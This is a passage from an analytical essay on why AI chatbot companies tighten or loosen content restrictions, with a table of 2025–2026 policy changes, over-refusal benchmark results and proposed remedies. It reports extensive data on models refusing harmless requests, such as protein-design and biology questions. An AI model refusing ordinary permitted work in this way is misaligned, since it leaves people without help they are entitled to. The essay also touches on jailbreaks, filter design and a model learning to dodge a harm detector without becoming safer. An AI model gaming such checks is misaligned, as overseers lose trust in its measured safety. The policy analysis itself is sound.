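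Many economists rejected the theory because some crises seemed to have no lasting effect on government spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that spending is the wrong measure because the lasting changes are in the government's power and the attitudes of the people who have held it. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the effects he considers most important don't appear in the data. Hall (2025) introduces later work that extends the model to crises that pile up. Chatbot companies have faced a similar run of crises, with the Raine lawsuit, the Grok scandal and the Tumbler Ridge shooting all falling between August 2025 and February 2026.

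Both theories allow for sudden tightening after a disaster. They disagree about the quiet periods, when Higgs expects controls to hold or keep growing and Rasmussen expects precautions to wear away. A chatbot company is probably closer to Rasmussen's picture, because it loses customers over its restrictions, whereas a government shifts most of the burden of its controls to citizens. OpenAI's extra caution about mental health fits this, since Altman announced within months that the company would relax it. But OpenAI's limits on teenagers have accumulated since 2025, supported by state laws, age-prediction software and child-safety groups, all of which remain after a scandal has passed.

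### Many small steps and a few large ones

Suppose that each month a company has a 30% chance of loosening its restrictions by one unit and, independently, a 5% chance of tightening them by six. Over 24 months, we should expect 7.2 loosenings, totaling 7.2 units, and 1.2 tightenings, also totaling 7.2 units (1.2 × 6). The expected net change is zero, even though loosening is six times as likely as tightening in any given month.

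If each tightening is four units, the tightenings should add up to 4.8 units and the company should end up 2.4 units looser. For tightenings of s units, the expected net loosening is 7.2 − 1.2s units, so the company should end up looser if s is below six and stricter if s is above six.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average. With tightenings of six units, there is a 29% chance that the company never tightens in the 24 months, in which case it ends up about seven units looser. Overall, it has about a 52% chance of ending looser than it started, a 42% chance of ending stricter and a 6% chance of ending unchanged. Someone who watched it for a single year would have a 54% chance of seeing no tightening, and might conclude that restrictions only loosen.

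The four-unit version can also combine the two theories. If a company tightens by six units in a crisis and later loosens by two, four units of tightening remain, as Higgs would expect. But the drift that Rasmussen described is fast enough to outweigh those four units.

Nobody has measured real changes in units like these. The result depends heavily on the size of each change, and a change that is large when measured by the number of requests it affects may be small when measured by the harm it prevents. The chances also wouldn't stay fixed, because after one scandal journalists and regulators look for the next.

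### Twelve changes from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI made one of the broadest loosenings in February 2025. It wrote in its new Model Spec that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", although it still ruled out detailed instructions for building a bomb. Even though the new version was less restrictive, the document had grown from around 10 pages to 63, according to TechYes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*.

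OpenAI also removed many of the warnings that ChatGPT displayed when a conversation might break its rules. AI News' *OpenAI Removes Content Warnings from ChatGPT to Reduce Denials* reports that an employee said the aim was to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials". Political complaints were part of the background. Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* recalls conservatives' anger when ChatGPT refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden.

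OpenAI presented these changes as improvements, but others saw a danger in them. The OECD's *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, which included the changes because they allowed more explicit content. (The "adult mode" in its title is not the feature that OpenAI later shelved.)

Restrictions on hacking and dangerous biology both tightened and loosened in 2026. Claude Fable 5, one of the models Anthropic had withdrawn in June, returned on 1 July with a new filter. The government had acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

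Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut blocks by about 85% but left virology and toxicology off limits. Fable 5 also limits requests about drug development and specialist biological research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

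The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026, because it couldn't restrict the model once people had downloaded the weights. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, this lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

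Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro counts as tightening only when compared with the version the company could have released. K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than that version, but far better than the model people already had. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability further, and that a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malicious software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI could greatly boost hacking.

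The table puts these cases beside others from the same two years. Most of the triggers are inferences from timing.

| Date | Change | Direction | Area | Stated reason | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI relaxes its content rules | Looser | Politics, sex, violence | Intellectual freedom | Complaints about bias and refusals |
| Apr 2025 | Civitai tightens its rules on extreme images | Tighter | Sexual content | Payment companies' rules | Payment companies |
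| Aug 2025 | OpenAI replaces older ChatGPT models with GPT-5 | Looser | General | Fewer flat refusals | Over-refusal |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic revises its usage policy | Both | Politics, hacking | Policy research; preventing cyberattacks | Users' objections; more capable models |
| Nov 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Tighter | Companionship | Teenagers' safety | Lawsuits and regulators |
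| Dec 2025 | OpenAI adds rules for under-18s | Tighter | Romance, risky behaviour | Teenagers' developmental needs | Lawsuits |
| Jan 2026 | xAI limits Grok's edits of real people | Tighter | Sexual images | Opposition to non-consensual nudity | Public scandal |
| Mar 2026 | Google AI Studio starts erasing whole answers | Tighter | Fiction | None announced | Unknown |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic adds a filter to Fable 5 | Tighter | Jailbreaks | Blocking a known technique | Export controls |
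| Aug 2026 | Anthropic relaxes Fable 5's biology filter | Looser | Biology | Fewer false alarms | Blocks on harmless questions |
| Oct 2026 | Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tighter | Hacking | Not extending hacking ability | Fear of AI-powered attacks |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI limits answers about weapons and past attacks | Tighter | Violence | Preventing violence | A mass shooting |

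The stated reason for the December 2025 change comes from OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Eight of the twelve changes are tightenings, three are loosenings and one is both. This count is only weak evidence against the case for asymmetry, because the table isn't a fair sample. Tightening often follows a scandal that journalists are already covering, while loosening often arrives as part of a better model. The switch to GPT-5 is only one row, even though it changed the answers hundreds of millions of people received.

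Companies also leave many changes unannounced, so a tally of announcements would miss them. These changes can go either way. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 would openly refuse less often, but the two unannounced changes that Dai and colleagues examined most closely, on Israel and abortion, were both tightenings. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found an unexplained loosening in two models. Both initially refused to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about the "genetic integrity" of human groups, but the next version of each did not refuse.

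### Whether early chatbots were too cautious

Companies might loosen restrictions mainly to correct a mistake. If they launched chatbots with rules that were much too strict, because they didn't yet know what would go wrong, they would loosen more than they tightened even if the pressures on them were balanced. This explanation and the pressure explanation predict different things.

| | Correcting excessive caution | Giving in to pressure |
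|---|---|---|
| Where loosening stops | When the chatbot refuses few harmless requests | When a harm becomes visible or costly |
| What comes before it | Evidence that the answers do little harm | Complaints, lost users or a looser rival |
| What happens to severe risks | Restrictions stay, or tighten as models become more capable | Restrictions weaken wherever enough customers object |

Some early models were clearly too cautious. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In its original 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused more than a third of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8%. So developers have removed most of the obviously mistaken refusals, while the models still refuse 60% to 98% of requests in harmful test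 sets. The same models refused 15% to 45% of a newer set of harmless requests that are harder to tell from dangerous ones, so by that measure developers could still loosen restrictions somewhat before they became too permissive.

But the first version of a chatbot wasn't always the strictest. Kireyev used logs of real conversations to compare how three versions of GPT-4 responded to the riskiest tenth of requests. The March 2023 version refused 11% of them, the November 2023 version refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%. OpenAI seems to have tightened its restrictions sharply and then loosened them partway, leaving the refusal rate well above where it began, much as Higgs would predict. Users asked each version different questions, so some of the change may have come from the questions.

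Refusal rates in other companies' models haven't all moved in the same direction either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer model in Alibaba's Qwen family refused slightly more. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 smaller models by asking them to answer as people from different backgrounds. Mistaken refusals fell almost to zero in newer Llama and Qwen models but rose in Google's Gemma 2, where one version wrongly refused 13% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive.

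Even a single model family can appear to both loosen and tighten. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used a set of statements about demographic groups and found that over-refusal rose from 6.6% in a Llama 2 model to 8.6% in a Llama 3.1 model. It also found larger differences between families than between generations, so a developer's general approach may matter more than any trend across the industry.

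The evidence on whether companies check for harm before they loosen restrictions is mixed. To support its February 2025 changes, OpenAI cited outside feedback, pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and a test of how well its models followed the Spec. None of these measured how much harm the newly permitted answers would do. Anthropic's figure of an 85% drop in biology blocks doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, which we would need to know to judge the change. OpenAI had a better case for relaxing its caution about mental health, because it estimated that undesirable answers on the subject had become much rarer, though it was also under heavy pressure to grow.

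Biology provides the best test of how models handle severe risks. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described almost the same task, but one targeted an ordinary human protein, one targeted a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one targeted either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes. In May 2026, they gave every request five times to each of 19 models.

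| Model | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, most dangerous target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a rough measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart. This difference fell from 67 points for Opus 4.5 to 23 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had greatly tightened its restrictions, but the older models already refused all the most dangerous requests, so almost all the extra refusals were of safer ones. Grok 4.20 scored 79 points, so a company can keep most of its protection while refusing far fewer of the safer requests.

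These results don't show that it was right to refuse every request in the most dangerous group. One of those requests was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be useful in an antidote.

Anthropic may well have been correcting excessive caution when it relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August, but that caution dated from 2026 rather than from the first chatbots. As models become more capable, companies seem to add broad restrictions quickly, then narrow them after seeing what the restrictions block. Each round of restrictions may therefore create new over-refusals to correct.

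Restrictions on hacking show a similar pattern. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text rather than their hacking ability, but Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its questions and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%, almost always because of restrictions on cyberattacks. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each refused about 41%. The newer restrictions evidently interfere less with this kind of work, but the results don't show whether more real attacks also get through.

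### Which restrictions moved which way

Restrictions have probably loosened overall for adults asking about politics or other everyday subjects. OpenAI relaxed its rules, newer GPT and Claude models refuse less, and models now get nearly perfect scores on the easiest tests of over-refusal. Exceptions include Google AI Studio's filter and ChatGPT's limits on describing past attacks.

Rules on sexual content have moved in both directions. OpenAI permitted more of it in fiction in early 2025 but then shelved its plan to allow erotica for verified adults, and xAI restricted sexual images of real people. Rules for minors have clearly become stricter. Restrictions on biology and hacking tightened as models became more capable, and Anthropic then narrowed some of them.

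Restrictions on severe risks have survived, but this is only weak evidence that companies are correcting excessive caution rather than giving in to pressure. Few customers want help with a biological weapon, and governments strongly object to companies providing it, so there was never much pressure to loosen these restrictions. Companies could have kept them even while giving in to pressure everywhere else.

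A better test is whether a company keeps safeguards against severe risks when many paying customers dislike those safeguards. Biologists and programmers both run into them in ordinary work. Anthropic has made its biology filter less intrusive, and its newer models refuse hacking-related requests less often, but it still bars virology and toxicology. So far, it appears to have narrowed its safeguards rather than abandoned them. If Anthropic later lifted the restrictions on those two fields without better filters or evidence of low risk, pressure would be a much more convincing explanation.

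Restrictions can also become less effective without anyone loosening them. A rule that lets a chatbot explain software flaws matters far more once a chatbot that is good at finding them replaces one that is bad at it. Kimi's increase from 33% to 81% is larger than any reduction from Moonshot's precautions.

### Meta's looser rules on speech

Social media offers a comparison, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its moderation and published some results. On 7 January 2025 it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. It also stopped using automated systems to look for minor violations, but kept them for serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" and expected it to remove fewer innocent people's posts by mistake.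 He also called the recent American elections a cultural tipping point, so evidence about mistakes wasn't his only reason.

Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 broadly matched his prediction. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. In every 10,000 views, that is roughly one more of bullying and harassment and two or three more of violent and graphic content.

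These figures suggest that Meta removed many mistakes with only a small rise in violations, which fits the excessive-caution explanation. But Meta counts violations of its current rules, so the figures leave out hateful posts that it now allows. One quarter is also a short time to judge a change in how people treat each other.

Meta loosened its rules in one large step, whereas the 24-month model assumes that loosenings are small and tightenings are large. The company kept its strictest enforcement for the most severe harms, much as the chatbot companies have. But Meta can estimate how common a violation is by sampling what people see, while the harm from a chatbot's answer often happens after the conversation ends. When OpenAI loosened its rules a month after Meta, it reported how well its models followed the new Spec but gave no estimate of mistaken refusals or harmful answers before and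 after the change.

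## What would offset the pressure to loosen

A company can loosen a restriction without showing how much harm the new answers will do. Courts, laws, outside testers and the company's own procedures could change that. But most remedies that make loosening harder also make it harder to remove bad restrictions.

### Making the company pay for harm

Liability makes a company pay for harm its chatbot causes. In the earlier example, users value a function at $1 million a month and it does $2 million of harm. Refusing to provide it costs the company $200,000 a month in cancelled subscriptions, so the company would keep the restriction if courts made it pay for more than a tenth of the harm.

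The same threat can make a company refuse too much. If the function caused only $500,000 of harm, lifting the restriction would do more good than harm. But a company that had to pay for all the harm would spend $500,000 to earn $200,000, so it would keep refusing. It would choose correctly in both cases if it paid for a fifth of the harm, because it collects only a fifth of the benefit. Victims would then need to get most of their compensation elsewhere. Courts don't set damages this way, and hardly anyone sues over a useful answer that a chatbot didn't give.

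Medicine offers some evidence of this overcaution. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that in American states that limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly patients with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order care that did little good. A company with the same fear might have its chatbot tell every user with a headache to see a doctor.

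Insurance replaces a rare, large loss with a regular premium. The manager in the earlier example faced a 1 in 100 chance of a scandal that would cost the company $100 million. An insurer would charge at least $1 million to cover that risk, and the premium would appear in the manager's budget before anything went wrong. Even a manager who planned to leave before the scandal broke would have to take the premium into account.

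This works only if insurers adjust the premium when the restrictions change, and they have few court verdicts to base it on. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. A small, uninsured company with little money has less to fear from a lawsuit, because it can go bankrupt instead of paying. Neither liability nor insurance helps when nobody can trace the harm to the chatbot.

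### Hearing from people who don't complain

A company can ask a random sample of people what they think instead of waiting for complaints. In the earlier example of a chatbot that refused questions about drug doses, 1% of a million users objected and posted a thousand complaints a day. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain about ten objectors. The sample should also include people who don't use the chatbot, since they may be the ones it harms.

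In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. They then trained a model on the results. It was about as capable as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and less biased on a standard test. The public can evidently help write usable rules, but the experiment didn't test whether a company would keep them when paying customers objected.

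A survey also gives mild approval and desperate need the same weight. The therapists and social workers who used Darcy's apps to document sexual violence would have lost almost any vote among Gemini's users. Panels are therefore better for measuring how many people object to a restriction than for deciding whether to keep it.

Another approach is to help users notice when a chatbot is too accommodating. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flags problems such as flattery and overconfidence. By default, it uses a model from a different company to judge each answer. After two weeks, nearly all participants reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the team found no clear change in their behavior. People who notice flattery might still complain about it more, but the study didn't examine this.

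### Removing the grievance

Companies can also reduce complaints by refusing fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a redesigned filter, meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first check, which uses little compute, monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. If it flags an exchange, a stronger filter checks both sides of the conversation and determines whether to block it. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one leads to further screening rather than a refusal.

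The original filter raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The new one refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use. Someone who asks 20 harmless questions a day would go from about one wrongful refusal every two weeks to one every 100 days. The extra computation also fell, from 23.7% to about 1%, so rivals without a filter have less of a price advantage over a company that keeps one.

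These averages hide large differences between topics. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 almost never refused ordinary medical questions in nine languages, but *BioFirewall* (2026) found that some Claude models often refused to assess harmless biological sequences. The tests below use different methods, so only large differences between their results are informative.

| Harmless requests | Model or filter | Refused or blocked |
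|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Anthropic's new filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
| Medical questions | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| Medical questions | GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| Biological sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% |
| Biological sequences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% |
| Questions written to look dangerous | Claude Opus 5's filter | 17.4% |
| Design tasks for ordinary human proteins | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |

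The last figure comes from Weidener and colleagues. A better filter can therefore satisfy most users while leaving biologists as frustrated as before. Biologists are a small group with a lot at stake, so they have reason to press the company.

A model can also easily achieve a low rate of false refusals by refusing almost nothing. In the same study, 13 of the 19 models refused fewer than 7% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, but ten of those 13 also let through more than a quarter of the plainly harmful requests. Grok 4.20, one of the three exceptions, refused every plainly harmful request, so a model can do well on both measures.

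Anthropic has also tried to make its blocks less annoying. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, then answered the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. But because the new model was better at hacking, the company deliberately kept a wide safety margin that would still block some harmless work.

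### Putting harm into the A/B test

A company can add a measure of harm to its A/B tests and set a limit on it in advance. For example, it could decide not to launch any version that makes signs of psychosis or mania at least 10% more common, no matter how many users come back.

The company then has to decide what counts as passing. It should collect enough data to rule out a rise above the limit. If it launches whenever it finds no significant rise, it may approve harmful versions just because its tests are small. With 157,000 people in each group and signs in 0.07% of users, it should expect about 110 cases in each group, and chance could easily make the groups differ by 29 cases. Even if the counts were equal, the new version could be raising the rate by about a quarter.

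The measure also has to stay separate from training. If engineers reward the model for avoiding the words the detector looks for, the model may learn to avoid them without becoming any safer. OpenAI's thumbs-up clicks had the same weakness as a check, because the model had been trained to earn them.

A longer test can reverse the result of a short one. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the lasting effects of search advertising. People who saw too many ads, or poor ones, learned to ignore them, so extra ads earned less over time than they did in short tests. Google used the method to justify halving the number of ads on mobile searches.

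A chatbot company that releases a more flattering version could keep 1% of users on the old one for six months and find out whether the others tire of the flattery. But this test would miss harm to people who don't use the chatbot, and the company would have to ask users about their health and relationships to tell satisfaction from dependence.

Staff may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's Model Behavior team did with HH. OpenAI's later promise to let such concerns block a launch would mean more if one named person outside the product team made the decision and any executive who overruled that person had to record why. However, a reviewer with a veto might become too cautious, for the same reasons as an FDA official.

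Reviewers also need someone to appeal to when executives overrule them. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, but nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. Those nine have duties to both the foundation's mission and the company's investors, which makes them less independent when judging a profitable launch.

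### Legal minimums for every company

A legal minimum for restrictions removes the advantage of loosening first. In the earlier example of two equally popular chatbots, each company gains $2 million a month by loosening its restrictions, whatever the other does. A fine of more than $2 million a month would make both prefer to stay strict. If the regulator caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 million a month.

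California's SB 243 has required minimum safeguards for companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

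Operators can't legally drop these protections to win Californian customers. But they can write weak protocols, and they have a reason not to find out users' ages, because the extra rules for minors depend on what the operator knows. The law also doesn't cover most restrictions, including those on scams and weapons. In 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called for a federal approach to age checks, or failing that, for states to coordinate their rules, because companies face different requirements in different states.

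The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026. Developers still choose most of their own safeguards, so the Act limits the risk they can accept more than it specifies what a chatbot must refuse.

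The US Congress had passed no comparable law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, describes three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Even if Congress passed one of these bills, companies could probably still decide everyday questions such as whether a chatbot should write torture scenes.

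In Tsoy's model, legal minimums raise investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits, which may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Legal minimums also cannot add a filter to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Counting incidents and testing restrictions

In aviation, reports of near misses reveal some of the dangers that did not lead to an accident. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. A chatbot company could record every answer its model should have refused to give, whether or not anyone was harmed. Staff would need similar protection, or they would have a reason not to report these answers.

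California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, usually within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of catastrophic risk and loss of control, so a fraud or suicide that followed an ordinary conversation would not normally count.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company has promised relevant data and anonymised examples but hasn't listed the figures it will include. OpenAI reported its more than 200 police referrals without an earlier total or the number of users or conversations they came from. If the next total is 300, readers won't know whether ChatGPT has more violent users, OpenAI has become better at finding them, or its staff now refer weaker cases.

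Individual cases aren't enough to judge the safeguards either. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violence, OpenAI linked to two news reports. In one, Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Outsiders would need to know how many referrals produced no result and how often the company wrongly ended a conversation or suspended an account.

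Publication can also reveal that a restriction was missing. Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Complaints about refusals would not have revealed this gap, because filters that are off don't refuse any requests.

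The most direct way to estimate the harm a restriction prevents is to compare people who use a model with the restriction and people who use it without. In a related trial Anthropic ran in 2025, volunteers tried to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Such a trial measures how much an answer could help, but not how many people would want to use it for harm. The same method would be much easier to apply to fake references or scam letters, since researchers could ask volunteers which letters were convincing.

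Testers also need to know which restriction they are measuring. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 5's filter blocked 17.4% of one set of harmless questions and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of the false refusals, and retraining the model would not have removed those.

Outsiders usually can't switch a filter off, so they need the company's cooperation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. However, it's a pilot, and OpenAI can stop inviting the assessors.

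### Requiring more evidence to loosen than to tighten

A company could demand strong evidence before it loosens a restriction and accept weaker evidence for tightening one. Suppose it estimates that loosening a rule would bring a net benefit of $400,000 a month, with a standard error of $300,000. There is then about a 91% chance that the change is beneficial. The company would loosen the rule if it required only better than even odds, but not if it required 95% confidence. If the estimate is right, the stricter standard costs $400,000 a month.

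The stricter standard makes sense if complaints and engagement metrics bias the estimate. If they inflate it by $500,000 a month, loosening the rule would lose the company $100,000 a month, and demanding more evidence would prevent a mistake. It also makes sense when the company can't reverse the change, as when Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

But the standard keeps a bad restriction in place when the company can get the evidence only by lifting the restriction. If a harm affects one user in a million, even a very large trial may be inconclusive, and the restriction stays because nobody can prove it unnecessary. The risk is greatest when the company adopted the restriction hastily after a scandal, on little evidence, because removing it then takes far more evidence than introducing it did.

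Tightening restrictions without evidence can also do harm. Weidener and colleagues found 23 protein-design requests that Claude Opus 4.7 usually refused and Opus 4.6 did not, and 21 of them concerned ordinary human proteins. Anthropic could have noticed this by testing the change on such requests first. The researchers, who work for a private company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested only protein design, so their results don't settle whether the change helped elsewhere.

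An expiry date would reduce this problem. A company could tighten a restriction quickly in an emergency but let it lapse after six months unless staff could show that it helped. For reversible changes, it could also loosen the restriction for a small random group and widen the trial if no harm appeared. Both would keep the stronger standard for severe harms, where a company should not wait for someone to be hurt to gather evidence.

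### Separate rules by age or profession

Companies can give different users different versions instead of choosing one rule for everyone. This protects teenagers when they are the ones at risk and the company can identify them, but it does not protect third parties.

Age checks make mistakes in both directions. Constantin reports that under the system OpenAI described in October 2026, adults mistaken for teenagers can confirm their age through an outside firm, Persona. A teenager mistaken for an adult has no reason to correct the error. Age checks also collect sensitive data, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worries about this more with smaller companies than with OpenAI. Character.AI's privacy terms, for example, allow it to share some user data with advertising partners.

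Separating users by age can make it easier to loosen restrictions for adults, as OpenAI hoped to do with erotica. Once children have their own version, child-safety groups have less reason to object to changes to the adult version, and vulnerable adults have no equally powerful group to speak for them.

Separating users by profession can reduce the pressure to loosen safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Once experts have Mythos, they have less reason to argue for looser safeguards on Fable, even though they are the people best able to make that argument.

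This separation protects the public version from pressure, but can also leave that version too strict. A student, a novelist or a researcher without a recognised employer may need the same answers and have no way to qualify. The separation also fails if approved users share their access, or if the company keeps relaxing its criteria until users need to do little more than pay to be verified. Anthropic recently expanded its verification programmes, which could mean that it found more legitimate users or that it has started to relax its criteria. Publishing the number of applications, approvals and cases of misuse would help outsiders tell the difference.

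### Lifting the block on toxicology

When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it kept blocking toxicology. Suppose Anthropic now proposes to lift that block for everyone.

| | With no remedies | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Who would notice? | Toxicologists, students and novelists who get refusals | Also outside testers and readers of published counts |
| Who would pay? | Mostly the victims of any poisoning | Also Anthropic and its insurer, if someone can trace the harm |
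| Who could object before the change? | Anthropic's own staff | Also a panel that includes non-users, outside assessors and, for severe risks, regulators |

Anthropic's records would include toxicologists who were refused help, but not any poisonings those refusals prevented. Even so, Anthropic judges in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has promised to maintain its filters against such help, so it would have to show that another safeguard was at least as good before lifting the whole block.

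Most toxicology has nothing to do with weapons. If a child has eaten a berry, a parent needs to know whether it's poisonous, and a refusal could do serious harm. Anthropic could permit emergency questions first, since advice on treating a poisoning gives a poisoner little help. Toxicologists could apply for access to Mythos in the meantime, so the company would not have to permit the whole subject to satisfy them.

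Before removing the block, Anthropic could give volunteers harmless stand-in tasks with and without it, and let outside assessors see the results. It could then remove the block for 1% of users and restore it automatically after 90 days unless the results justified keeping it off. A trial that size would show how many toxicologists the change helped, but would probably be far too small to detect an extra poisoning. Liability would still matter, because a chat log might connect Anthropic to a death. But if the poisoner had deleted the log, the victim's family might never learn that a chatbot was involved.
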